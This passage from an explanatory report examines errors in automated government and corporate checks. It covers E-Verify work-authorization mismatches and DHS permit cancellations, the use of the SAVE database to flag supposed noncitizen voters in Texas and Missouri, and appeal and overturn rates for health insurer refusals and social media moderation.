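When a worker successfully contests a mismatch with SSA, the agency usually corrects its record, as it did in the great majority of name cases. The Social Security part of the next employer's check should then go through.

When Westat studied E-Verify, a worker could clear a DHS mismatch, change jobs and get the same mismatch again. The USCIS employees who settled these contests could clear the case, but neither they nor their direct supervisors could change the data that had caused the mismatch. They could add a comment about the error, but Westat couldn't establish that anyone routinely read the comments. Some employees advised workers to have the right agency correct the record, and others advised them to use the name on their immigration document next time. Often they gave no advice.

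Westat proposed that E-Verify keep a record of resolved name mismatches and not issue a worker another one for the same reason unless DHS's records showed that the worker was no longer authorized to work.

USCIS staff told Westat that they were allowed to ask workers only for copies of DHS documents, not for something like a marriage certificate. DHS documents were generally enough. But a woman whose immigration file still had her old surname could not use her marriage certificate at this stage, even though it was the obvious proof of her name change. Westat recommended allowing it.

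### The fault of April and May 2025

The route from the Social Security office back to E-Verify failed again in 2025, this time because of a technical problem. DHS announced on May 19 that the problem had affected mismatches involving SSA that employers referred between April 9 and May 5. Thompson (2025) explains in *DHS E-Verify System Error May Require Employer Correction* that some workers may have received a final nonconfirmation even though they had visited an SSA office and done what the process required. The affected cases included those of workers with mismatches at both agencies who had visited SSA but hadn't contacted DHS.

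DHS told employers not to dismiss workers or take other action against them because of these results, and to open a new case for each worker. Employers that had already opened a new case in which the worker was cleared did not need to do anything more. Thompson, a lawyer who advises employers, does not say how many workers were affected.

For the earliest cases, referred on April 9, the normal limit of ten federal working days would have expired on April 23. An employer could therefore have held a wrong final nonconfirmation for almost four weeks before the announcement, and E-Verify's rules allowed it to dismiss the worker at any point during that time.

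Bloomberg Law's *E-Verify Glitch Causes Mistakes Requiring Employer Correction* (2025) reported the next day that the alert had been posted on E-Verify's website. The alert's instructions were for employers, which works for workers who are still employed. A worker dismissed on May 1 would have had to come across the alert, recognize that it applied to their case and persuade a former employer to act. Thompson lists no step for workers already dismissed, such as an offer of reinstatement or back pay.

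The March 2025 fault, which affected people who had shown green cards or work permits, did less damage because it produced wrong mismatches, which workers could still contest. E-Verify's *Alert* (2025) asked employers to close those cases and submit them again, and to submit a new case if one had already ended in a final nonconfirmation. Here too the worker depended on the employer reading the alert, but a worker who contested in the ordinary way could have got through without it, unlike in April, when the fault hurt the workers who had contested.

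### What is left after a final nonconfirmation

The remedy in both alerts was to open a new case. This is sensible because a new check takes seconds and will clear anyone whose records are now in order. But only an employer can open a case, and employers have little reason to do so unless a fault has been announced. Hahn points out that E-Verify has no formal appeal after a final nonconfirmation. In practice, this means nobody is obliged to look again if the worker asks.

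A dismissed worker can still correct the Social Security record after the deadline. This won't reopen the old case, but it should prevent the same mismatch at the next job. Self Check, a service USCIS launched in March 2011, lets people test their own details against the records. It could show the worker that the records are now right, but it has no effect on a closed case.

If the employer was at fault, for example by never handing over the notice, the worker can complain to the Justice Department office. The complaint covers the employer's conduct, not whether the final nonconfirmation was correct. A worker who never saw the notice may not know there are grounds to complain.

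Finally, the employer may keep the worker. Westat's earlier evaluations found that some employers were slow to dismiss people after a final nonconfirmation, or didn't dismiss them at all, and didn't record this in the system. Some of those workers were surely authorized, and an employer who had known them for years at another branch or had seen their papers may have been right to trust them. Others were unauthorized. This informal remedy helps both groups, and the employer risks a penalty for using it.

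### Work permits that DHS cancels after hiring

Since 2025, some workers have faced a negative result without first getting a mismatch. E-Verify clears them when they are hired, and DHS later cancels the permit they showed. Employers find out through the Status Change Report.

The first people on the Status Change Report were migrants from Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela who had entered under a temporary permission called parole. Buchanan (2026), in *DHS Adds “Invalidated” EADs, Through Expired TPS, to E-Verify Status Change Reports*, writes that most of them had work permits that had not expired when DHS revoked them. (An EAD is a work permit, and TPS is Temporary Protected Status, which the government grants to people from countries in crisis.) Lawsuits followed, and the Supreme Court allowed DHS to go ahead. The August 2026 extension added much more varied groups.

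On November 17, 2026, USCIS posted further guidance on how employers can identify workers with invalidated permits, according to Littler's *E-Verify Update* (2026). The headline says employers "must now monitor" them. In August, E-Verify's bulletin to employers had still described the report as an available resource.

Under the bulletin, when a worker's permit appears, the employer must reverify the worker on Form I-9 but must not open a new E-Verify case. The worker must show another unexpired document that proves the right to work. The worker chooses which one, and the employer may not insist on a particular document or reject one that reasonably appears genuine.

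That last instruction leaves the worker without the protections that come with a mismatch: the Further Action Notice, the eight working days to contact an agency, the agency's duty to answer, and the ban on dismissing the worker in the meantime. Without a new case, there is no mismatch. A different rule still gives the worker some protection. Employers may not dismiss someone only because of the E-Verify notice, as National Law Review reported in 2025, and must first give the worker the chance to show another document.

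The law firm Quarles, in *The Top Five Things to Know about E-Verify’s New “Status Change Report”*, tells employers that workers whose permits were revoked "may or may not receive an individual revocation notice" from DHS. DHS doesn't collect revoked permits, so a worker can carry one that looks valid until the date printed on it. Some workers will first learn that something is wrong when a manager asks for new papers.

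A worker who thinks DHS has made a mistake can get little help from the employer. According to Equifax's *USCIS Issues FAQs on E-Verify Status Change Report and EAD Revocations*, USCIS says the employer must reverify the worker if the number on the permit used for the E-Verify case matches one on the Status Change Report, even if the worker disputes the revocation. This is reasonable in that the employer can't judge the dispute, but it leaves the worker to take up the error with DHS without an open case, a deadline or a protected job.

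No one knows how often such errors happen. DHS may well be right about nearly all the cancelled permits, but a worker whose permit is cancelled can still have the right to work. Under the August rules, DHS can invalidate the permit of an applicant for asylum or permanent residence when it denies the application, when the applicant withdraws it, or when DHS *approves* it. After an approval, the worker has a stronger right to work than before but appears on the same list as people who have lost theirs.

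Most of these workers should be able to fix this by showing a green card or another document that reflects their new status. Workers whose new cards haven't arrived may find it harder, much like the visitors in 2009 whose arrival records were still in the mail. An employer that doesn't know a permit can be cancelled because the worker's new status was approved may take the listing as proof that the worker must be dismissed.

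Only employers that use E-Verify receive the report. Buchanan suggests that employers not required to join may want to weigh this before enrolling, and he expects the heaviest effects in hospitality, construction, agriculture and elder care, where many employees hold these permits. If DHS cancelled the permits of two home health aides on the same day and only one worked for an employer that uses E-Verify, that aide could have to find new papers at short notice while the other kept working with a card that looks valid.

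## What happened when the same records were used to check voters?

A second USCIS system, the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements service (SAVE), also uses the records that E-Verify searches. Since 1987, agencies that grant benefits such as unemployment insurance or health care have used SAVE to check applicants' immigration status. In 2025 the Trump administration rebuilt the system so that states could search their entire voter rolls for noncitizens, who may not vote in federal elections.

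Voters are harder to reach than new hires. A new hire is usually at the workplace, with papers nearby, when a mismatch comes back. A registered voter may have signed up years ago and has no request pending. The voter will probably learn of the result, if at all, from a letter sent to whatever address the county has. The county often has no document to check the result against, because most states only ask people who register to swear, under penalty of perjury, that they are citizens.

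### From benefit applicants to whole voter rolls

Election officials regularly remove people from voter rolls who have moved, died or otherwise become ineligible (Morse, Orey and Bautista, 2025, *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance*). SAVE was little help with this work before 2025, as Friedman and Orey (2026) explain in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*. Each query cost a fee, officials had to enter people one at a time, and they needed a number that DHS had issued to the person, which election offices rarely have. SAVE also didn't search Social Security data, so it returned nothing about citizens born in the United States.

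On March 25, 2025, President Trump ordered DHS to give state and local authorities free access to federal systems for checking voters' citizenship. USCIS then dropped the fees, let officials upload thousands of records at once, connected SAVE to Social Security and State Department databases, and allowed searches by full Social Security number or just its last four digits. Under a data-sharing agreement with SSA, SAVE could draw on the records of everyone who has ever applied for a Social Security number, over 500 million people, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the change. The government had not disclosed the agreement, and its details came out in a lawsuit months later.

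USCIS worked fast because the order gave it 30 days. David Jennings, the deputy head of its verification division, said on a June 2025 call, "We tested it and deployed it to our users in two weeks." ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, which obtained a recording of the call, concluded in February 2026 that DHS had rushed SAVE into use while it was still adding data. Jennings's superior, Brian Broderick, denied that the work was reckless, unplanned or untested.

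By October 2025 state voting agencies had submitted more than 46 million queries. A year later, Friedman and Orey counted 101 election offices in 29 states with agreements to use SAVE. Other states held back because of concerns about its accuracy, about privacy, and about DHS possibly using the data for immigration enforcement.

### How a naturalized citizen becomes a "potential noncitizen"

Suppose a nurse came to the United States on a work visa in 2005 and got a Social Security number that year. She became a citizen in 2016 and registered to vote at the ceremony, but she never told SSA. In 2025 her state uploads her name, birth date and Social Security number to SAVE.

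SAVE first checks SSA's citizenship records, which still show her status from 2005. Because they don't list her as a citizen, DHS searches its other databases. As in E-Verify, the search can miss her naturalization record without an A-number. Her voter registration doesn't include one, and SAVE can't always work it out from her other details. If SAVE doesn't find the record, it returns her name to the state as a potential noncitizen.

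Under E-Verify, a worker can settle a mismatch with DHS itself, but the nurse deals with her county, which can accept her naturalization certificate but can't correct the federal record. In April 2026, Jane Nelson, then the Texas secretary of state, asked USCIS to tell her office whenever it confirmed the citizenship of someone SAVE had flagged. She had received no reply by mid-July, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

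New data can clear a voter even when nothing about the voter has changed. Late in 2025 a Missouri official asked USCIS why a person whom SAVE had identified as a noncitizen in October came up as a citizen in a later search. USCIS answered that DHS had gained access to passport data in the meantime. It added that some of the most accurate citizenship information, held by DHS itself, still could not be searched without the DHS identifier, and that improvements could take until March. So in the first months of bulk searches, a naturalized citizen's result could depend on whether she had a US passport and when her state ran the search.

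Texas had already wrongly flagged citizens without using SAVE. In 2019 the state announced that 95,000 registered voters might be noncitizens and that more than half of them had voted. Many were naturalized citizens whose state records were out of date, and Texas settled a lawsuit by agreeing to new procedures.

### How many flagged voters were citizens

Texas uploaded its whole roll of more than 18 million voters and in October 2025 announced 2,724 potential noncitizens. Missouri searched only about 6,000 voters whom it already had some reason to suspect. These are the results in some of the counties that ProPublica and The Texas Tribune examined:

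| County | Flagged | Later cleared | Share cleared | What cleared them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% | Revised state list |
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% | Revised state list |
| Moore, Texas | 11 | 6 | 55% | County inquiries |
| Potter, Texas | 9 | 3 | 33% | Driver's license records |
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14% | Voters' own proof |
| Travis, Texas | 97 | 11 | 11% | Driver's license records |

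Brianna Lennon, the clerk in Boone County, pulled the registration forms. The second one on her list had the initials of a member of her staff, who had helped the man register at his naturalization ceremony.

The shares differ so much partly because the two states checked different groups of people. Missouri probably suspected mostly voters with some old record of being a noncitizen, which naturalized citizens also have. The evidence also differed. Missouri's lists shrank because the state sent out new ones in January 2026, after DHS added the passport data, though a state spokesperson didn't say what prompted the revision. The people still listed, 133 in St. Louis County and 33 in Boone, were not confirmed noncitizens either.

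The two newsrooms also surveyed all 177 Texas counties that had flagged voters, and 97 sent data. In those 97, more than 5 percent of the people flagged had proved they were citizens, which amounted to at least 87 voters in 29 counties. The true number could be higher because the count includes only people whose proof of citizenship a county had already seen, and some of these counties had only mailed notices.

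Utah's audit, which used SAVE in April 2026, gives the best idea of how many noncitizens are registered to vote. Among more than 2 million registrations, officials identified 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones. Together, they make up about one registration in 40,000.

The Bipartisan Policy Center published the first systematic study of SAVE's accuracy in December 2026. *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026) reports that SAVE flagged 0.018 percent of the voters it checked, and that 22 percent of the people it flagged were citizens. The Center thinks the true share of citizens is "likely higher." Its detailed data came from four jurisdictions, so the national share may differ.

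Some press accounts have misreported the 22 percent figure, which is a share of the people SAVE flagged, as News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) correctly reports. Nissenbaum's *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (2026) says that SAVE misidentified "at least one in five American voters as noncitizens." At that rate, Texas alone would have had over 3.6 million wrongly flagged voters, but its whole list of flagged voters had 2,724 names. If both of the Center's figures apply to the same voters, SAVE wrongly flagged about 0.004 percent of those it checked, or one in 25,000.

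SAVE wrongly flags a far smaller share of the people it checks than E-Verify does. But a flag from SAVE is no more trustworthy than a mismatch from E-Verify, because so few registered voters are noncitizens. On Westat's assumptions, about 16 percent of E-Verify's first negative answers in fiscal year 2009 went to authorized workers, while at least 22 percent of SAVE's flags were wrong.

The one-in-25,000 figure also spreads the errors over all voters, though most of the people at risk were born abroad. The share of naturalized voters whom SAVE flagged would be a better measure of the burden. That share must be considerably higher, but no one can calculate it from the published totals.

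### What officials did with the lists

In November 2025, Missouri sent its counties lists of flagged voters and told them to temporarily bar those voters from voting while the state checked SAVE's findings. Local clerks traded examples on a group call and recognized neighbors, colleagues and people they had helped to register among the flagged voters. In St. Louis, the Board of Election Commissioners followed its attorney's advice and changed nobody's status. About 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the Missouri House that there were better ways than SAVE to keep noncitizens off the rolls.

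In January, Missouri told counties to restore the voters SAVE had flagged in error. Citizens flagged in error in counties that followed the first instruction had therefore been unable to vote for around two months. To the state's credit, they did not have to do anything to be restored. However, a voter could be suspended and restored without hearing about either. Zuzana Kocsisova, a St. Louis resident who became a citizen in 2019, learned from a reporter that SAVE had flagged her.

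A spokesperson for Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, defended the suspensions by citing laws that let officials change a voter's status during an investigation, for example when there are signs the voter has moved. Those laws don't directly address citizenship. Asked whether it was a problem to bar people from voting before verifying the findings, Hoskins said that was a "good point."

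Texas left flagged voters on the rolls but made them prove their citizenship. Nelson's office sent the names to the counties, which mailed notices and cancelled the registration of anyone who didn't answer within 30 days. State law requires counties to restore a registration at once if the voter later shows proof, even at the polls on Election Day. Answering took perhaps an hour for an eligible voter with a certificate or passport at hand, but eligible voters who had moved or thrown the letter away were removed from the rolls.

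Nelson told the counties not to treat a SAVE result as conclusive. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that her office considered the results strong matches but directed counties to handle them as weak ones so that they would investigate first. Many counties weren't sure how to investigate. Some waited for guidance, others simply mailed the notices, and a few declined to remove people who hadn't replied. Dee Wilcher, a clerk in Anderson County, said she gave voters "many chances."

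The obvious first check was against the records of the Texas Department of Public Safety, which issues driver's licenses. The department requires proof of citizenship from people who register to vote through it, and keeps copies. An early report by The Texas Tribune found that at least 193 of the 565 flagged voters in seven counties had registered that way. Some of the 193 may still not be citizens, because the department also keeps copies of green cards and visas, and county officials could have registered some people by mistake.

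The counties that did ask the department learned that some of their flagged voters had already proved their citizenship. Potter County quickly confirmed that three of its nine had proof on file, and Randall County found that one in five of its flagged voters had a US passport. Travis County's voter registrar, Celia Israel, asked the state for help, and Nelson's office sent her to the department, which told her that state law didn't allow it to help her directly. She didn't learn until December that 11 of the county's 97 flagged voters had already given the department proof of citizenship. Voters whom a county cleared this way didn't have to do anything.

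The state did not ask the department to check all 2,724 names until May 4, 2026, about six months after the counties had received them. The department finished on June 16. That summer, The Texas Tribune reported, the state elections director, Christina Adkins, told counties to reinstate the citizens the department had identified, without requiring those voters to do anything. Running the same check before sending out the lists would have taken about six weeks and spared those citizens the notices. The check can still be wrong, though. Nelson told USCIS that some driver's license records were out of date on citizenship, which is why her office urged counties to use every available source.

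### People who never answered

Nobody has published a count of the citizens who lost their Texas registrations, or of how many flagged voters turned out to be noncitizens. Denton County shows why the second number is hard to get. Its 84 flagged voters fell into three groups:

- 12 proved that they were citizens.
- 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, and county staff had registered them anyway. None of them had voted.
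- 58 didn't reply, or the post office returned their notices, and the county cancelled their registrations.

SAVE's error rate was between 14 percent, if all 58 people whose status was unknown were noncitizens, and 83 percent, if all of them were citizens. Of the 26 people whose status the county could establish, 12 (46 percent) were citizens, but those 26 may not be typical. The county's elections administrator, Frank Phillips, said his "gut feeling" was that more of the flagged voters were citizens than not.

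A person might ignore the notice because they aren't a citizen, but they might equally have moved, taken the letter for a scam, or seen no point in defending a vote they rarely use. Some citizens may be afraid to answer. Broderick has said that when SAVE flags voters as noncitizens, DHS also receives their names for possible criminal investigation, since falsely claiming citizenship to register is a crime. A naturalized citizen who knew this might hesitate to send the government more papers. It is unclear whether a county's finding that someone is a citizen ends the federal referral.

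An unanswered notice is therefore as ambiguous as an uncontested E-Verify mismatch, and probably more so. A worker who ignores a mismatch risks losing their job, but a voter who ignores a letter in November may notice no consequence until the next election.

### The case for SAVE

SAVE's defenders are right that it has flagged very few people. By February 2026, at least seven states with about 35 million registered voters between them had reported roughly 4,200 flags, or about 0.01 percent. That is few enough for election offices to check by hand.

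SAVE also found people who shouldn't have been registered. The 14 in Denton County had been honest on their forms, and the county had made the mistake. Several clerks in Texas heard from voters who had misunderstood the eligibility question when they got a driver's license. An election official in Yavapai County, Arizona, who ran the whole roll through SAVE, wrote that this had exposed significant vulnerabilities in the system. Lucas (2026), in *7 States Uncovered Noncitizen Voter Registrations as SAVE Act Debate Heightens*, counted at least seven states that had identified noncitizens on their rolls by June of that year. According to PolitiFact, Florida investigated more than 835 people using SAVE and other methods, and judged 198 to be "likely noncitizens." The state has more than 13.3 million registered voters.

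Texas officials who found errors in SAVE still thought it was useful. Nelson called it "a critically important data set" in the same letter where she raised concerns about its accuracy. Adkins said that most of SAVE's data agreed with the driver's license records. USCIS staff also review some records by hand, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that these reviews were 98 percent accurate in 2025.

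USCIS's main defense is that the states decide what to do with the results. Broderick said that if SAVE can't verify a voter's citizenship, the state must determine whether the person belongs on the roll. This is a sensible way to use the tool, but the federal government hasn't consistently treated the results that way. DHS promoted SAVE in April 2026 by saying it had identified 24,000 potential noncitizens, according to The Washington Times (2026). In July, President Trump said in a televised address that his administration had found more than 250,000 noncitizens on the rolls of just four states. Over a month later, those states were still asking for proof, or even for a complete list of names, according to OPB's *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* (2026).

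Such counts can mislead even when the flags are right. DHS reported about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia, but most were applicants whom the state was already holding in "pending" status while it investigated their citizenship, according to the secretary of state's office in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Most noncitizen voters DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (2026). Only about 150 of those identified had ever voted, in a state with 8.1 million registered voters.

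The Bipartisan Policy Center's study concluded that SAVE performs poorly as "the sole arbiter of whether a person is a citizen" but has value as an initial screen. Jack Friedman, the study's lead author, said that SAVE can confirm the citizenship of most voters, but its noncitizen results need careful vetting with additional information. This seems right on the evidence so far. If a state cancelled every flagged registration without checking, at least one in five of the people removed would be citizens. If it ignored SAVE, it would miss people like the 14 in Denton County. Looking through its own files first would leave the state with a short list to resolve, and fewer citizens would get a letter.

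### *League of Women Voters v. Department of Homeland Security*

Voting rights groups sued over the expansion, saying that USCIS had not first told the public how it would collect, store and use the data, as the law requires. In June 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the 2025 changes in *League of Women Voters v. Department of Homeland Security*, ruling that they violated privacy and voting rights. The administration paused some of SAVE's features in response. In July another federal judge ordered DHS to restore access for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana because of an earlier settlement with those states.

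The June ruling applied only to new searches, so Texas and other states could go on investigating people SAVE had already flagged. On September 25, 2026, less than six weeks before the midterm elections, the Supreme Court allowed the expanded SAVE to resume.

Richer (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It’s Not as Big a Deal* that the order was unlikely to change election administration much and might even slightly improve the accuracy of voter rolls. Singh (2026) had warned in June, in *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program*, that misuse of SAVE could disenfranchise citizens and erode trust in elections. These claims are partly about different effects, since SAVE flags too few people to change the size of a state's electorate much but can still keep an individual citizen from voting.

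The Bipartisan Policy Center doubts that election offices can rely on SAVE for long unless Congress gives it explicit legal authority. In a second report in December 2026, it proposed that Congress adapt a different system, Help America Vote Verification, which SSA set up in 2004 to verify people who register with a Social Security number. That system doesn't currently check citizenship. The Center expects that it could be more acceptable to election officials than SAVE and potentially more accurate. Its accuracy would depend on where its citizenship data came from. If it used only SSA's existing records, it would flag the nurse who naturalized in 2016 for the same reason SAVE does.

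## How often do people appeal automated refusals, and how often do they win?

Denton County never learned how many of the 58 voters who didn't respond were citizens. It is similarly unknown how many uncontested refusals by health insurers and social media companies were wrong, and there are far more of them. But US and EU rules require many of these companies to publish how many refusals people dispute and how many the companies then reverse. Few people appeal, but those who do often win. Workers are known to contest about one in nine E-Verify mismatches and win about nine in ten of those contests. That appeal rate is ordinary compared with the rates for insurers and social media companies, but the overturn rate is unusually high.

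### Refusals by health insurers

Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Nearly every enrollee needs the insurer's advance approval, called prior authorization, for some expensive care, such as chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research nonprofit KFF, insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests that year, or 7.7 percent, wholly or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those appealed.

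The rates vary a lot by company. Enrollees appealed 1.6 percent of Kaiser's refusals and 19.9 percent of CVS's. They won 51 percent of their appeals at Kaiser and 95.5 percent at Centene, which also had the second-highest refusal rate. Centene could probably have approved many of those requests at the start, though KFF notes that the doctor's first request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. In those cases, the refusal was defensible based on the file the insurer had, but the patient still waited.

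Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires advance approval for only a few services. In fiscal year 2022, patients or providers appealed 6.4 percent of its 72,029 refusals and won 28.7 percent of those appeals. The types of services involved explain some of the difference in success rates from Medicare Advantage. Appeals over equipment such as power wheelchairs and artificial legs succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 22.2 percent for a list of outpatient procedures that are often cosmetic, such as eyelid surgery.

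Plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, have by far the lowest appeal rate. These claims arrive after treatment, so a refusal may leave the patient with a bill instead of a delay. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused 19 percent of in-network claims, or about 85 million. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these refusals, about three in a thousand, and insurers upheld 66 percent of those they reconsidered. Customers who lose can sometimes go to an outside reviewer, and at least 5,881 did. KFF couldn't calculate how often they won because the government withholds small counts.

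Figures for 2025 come from a rule that requires insurers to post their own rates online. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the overturn rate for appealed prior authorization denials was 67 percent in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in the private plans that run most of Medicaid (the program for people on low incomes), and 43 percent in the marketplace. The Medicare Advantage figure covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest companies and is weighted by enrollment, so it isn't evidence that insurers got tougher after 2024. The rule requires percentages but not counts, so there is no appeal rate for 2025.

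The gap between the three programs may come from their appeal rules and have little to do with the quality of the first decisions. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two programs. The inspector general of the federal health department has suggested that this gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to review first appeals more carefully.

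None of these figures separates refusals by software from refusals by people. Insurers do use AI to review requests, and they typically answer in about a day, which is consistent with a partly automated process but doesn't prove one. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approved or refused with such technology.

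### Removed posts and closed accounts

Social media companies publish more about automation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain removals and suspensions to users, handle complaints, and report the numbers. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the company removed 23.8 million pieces of users' content in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81 percent of them automatically. Users filed 2.25 million complaints, and Meta restored 786,034 items, equal to 35 percent of the complaints. It also closed 108.7 million accounts, 97 percent of them automatically, mostly for "account integrity," a category that presumably consists largely of fake accounts. Account holders complained about 3.5 percent of those closures and got 23 percent of the disputed accounts back. These rates are approximate because some complaints concern removals from an earlier period.

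Meta doesn't say how many complaints concerned automated removals, but a breakdown by type of violation gives a rough idea:

| Reason for removal | Removed automatically | Appeal rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 4% | 27% |
| Adult nudity | 94% | 14% | 55% |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 3% | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23% | 17% |
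| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18% | 16% |

Users won appeals more often in the three categories where software made nearly all the removals. This could be because software makes more mistakes than people do, because photos and links are easier to judge on a second look than insults, or because reviewers are more willing to overrule software than a colleague. Users also complained less about removals in these categories, perhaps because many of the removed items were spam and the senders didn't care.

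On other platforms it's often unclear which decisions were automated. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with the EU's public database, to which platforms must submit each decision. Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of full automation but labeled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X labeled nearly all of its decisions as manual, although it made them almost as soon as the content appeared. TikTok, by contrast, reported that its systems handled 93.8 percent of violating content without human review, according to Social Media Today.

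The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 30 percent of the 165 million decisions users appealed across all platforms were overturned. It doesn't include the total number of decisions, so it gives no appeal rate.

Users who lose an appeal to the platform can go, free of charge, to an independent dispute body certified by an EU country. These bodies side with users more often than the platforms do, but their headline rates can include cases that nobody reviewed. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026. In about 2,900 of these, staff saw the disputed content, and they disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. In the other 7,378, the platform didn't send the content, so the user won by default. Counting these defaults as wins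 would raise the overturn rate to 88 percent.

The 59 percent also combines complaints that a platform took something down with complaints that it left something up. The rate was 52 percent for removed content and 35 percent for suspended accounts. The figure for suspended accounts comes from fewer than 150 decisions out of more than 5,000 eligible cases, because platforms rarely supplied the material.

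*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and three colleagues, reports that User Rights, a German dispute settlement body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of its concluded cases, and in 72.1 percent of those where it examined the substance. Two of the five researchers work for User Rights, and the other three work for a company that sells moderation services. The paper acknowledges that the bodies' decisions don't bind the platforms, and that complainants got what they had asked for in 69 percent of cases at TikTok but in fewer than 7 percent at Meta.

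People who want a post taken down do much worse in the platforms' own appeals. Meta received 1.94 million complaints from users whose reports about Facebook content it had rejected, and removed the content in about 10 percent of those cases. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a European Parliament member's question to the Commission, cites a test by the campaign group HateAid in which the success rate of such complaints fell from 24 percent in 2024 to 7.2 percent in 2025. Yet Appeals Centre Europe overturned 63 percent of the decisions to leave content up that it reviewed. Those cases were surely stronger than average, since somebody had cared enough to pursue them that far, and the reviewers were also different. The published figures can't show how much each factor contributed.

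### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose an automated check refuses 100 people, 10 of them appeal, and 8 win. The 80 percent success rate covers only the 10 people who appealed, so it doesn't show how many of the 100 refusals were wrong. That number could be anywhere from 8, if the other 90 refusals were all correct, to 98, if they were all mistakes.

If a is the appeal rate and w is the overturn rate, the share of refusals that were wrong lies between aw and 1 − a(1 − w). This range is 1 − a wide, so a change in the overturn rate shifts it up or down, but only a higher appeal rate narrows it.

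| Refusals | Number | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Share that may have been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Traditional Medicare prior authorization, fiscal 2022 | 72,029 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% to 95% |
| Marketplace in-network claims, 2024 | 85 million | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% to 99.8% |
| Facebook content removed in the EU, first half of 2025 | 23.8 million | 9.5% | 35% | 3% to 94% |
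| Facebook accounts closed in the EU, first half of 2025 | 108.7 million | 3.5% | 23% | 0.8% to 97% |

Nobody thinks the true values are near the top of these ranges, but the marketplace numbers rule out almost nothing, so that belief has to come from something other than the appeal figures.

People who appeal aren't a random sample of the people refused, so the overturn rate can differ from the error rate. A patient is more likely to appeal if the doctor thinks the refusal is absurd and offers to write a letter, which pushes the overturn rate above the error rate. This is probably the usual pattern. But the overturn rate can also fall below the error rate, for example if scammers routinely appeal every removed post while people whose holiday photos are wrongly removed just post another one.

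Even the lower limit assumes that every reversal corrects a mistake. An insurer that approves a request once a missing scan arrives was not necessarily wrong to refuse it earlier. Meta says of its own figures that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored." Reviewers can also wrongly uphold or reverse a refusal.

### Who appeals and who gives up

None of these figures break appellants down by income, education or illness. Medicare Advantage insurers, for example, give the government only totals for each contract, which usually covers several plans.

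The closest evidence is KFF's 2023 survey of insured adults. Of those who had had a problem with their insurance in the past year, one in ten had filed a formal appeal. Among all respondents, 40 percent believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51 percent weren't sure, and 9 percent thought they didn't. Awareness was lowest among marketplace customers, at 34 percent, compared with 45 percent in Medicaid and 58 percent in Medicare. Marketplace customers also appeal far less than Medicare Advantage enrollees. Lower awareness could be one cause, but the two groups' refusals are so different that the comparison is weak evidence.

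In *Administrative Burden*, the public policy scholars Herd and Moynihan (2018) divide the burden of dealing with an agency into learning costs (finding out what exists and whether it applies to you), compliance costs (forms, documents, waiting, travel) and psychological costs (such as stress and stigma). An appeal can involve all three, and people often have to appeal when they are ill or have just lost an income.

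The best evidence on who gives up comes from applications for benefits, not from appeals. Deshpande and Li's *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019) is a study of what happened when the Social Security Administration closed field offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10 percent, but the number of people who ended up receiving benefits fell by 16 percent. If the closings had mainly put off people with weak claims, the number of recipients would have fallen by a smaller percentage than applications. The drop was largest among people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions.

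Notices also affect whether people claim what they are owed. Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, ran an experiment with the US tax agency on 35,050 people who had failed to claim a tax credit for low earners even after a first letter. Sending a second letter got more of them to claim. A simpler letter did better, and so did one that displayed the amount of money at stake more prominently. Attempts to reduce stigma or the fear of an audit made no difference. These people were probably owed the money, so their failure to respond to the first letter was poor evidence that they had no claim.

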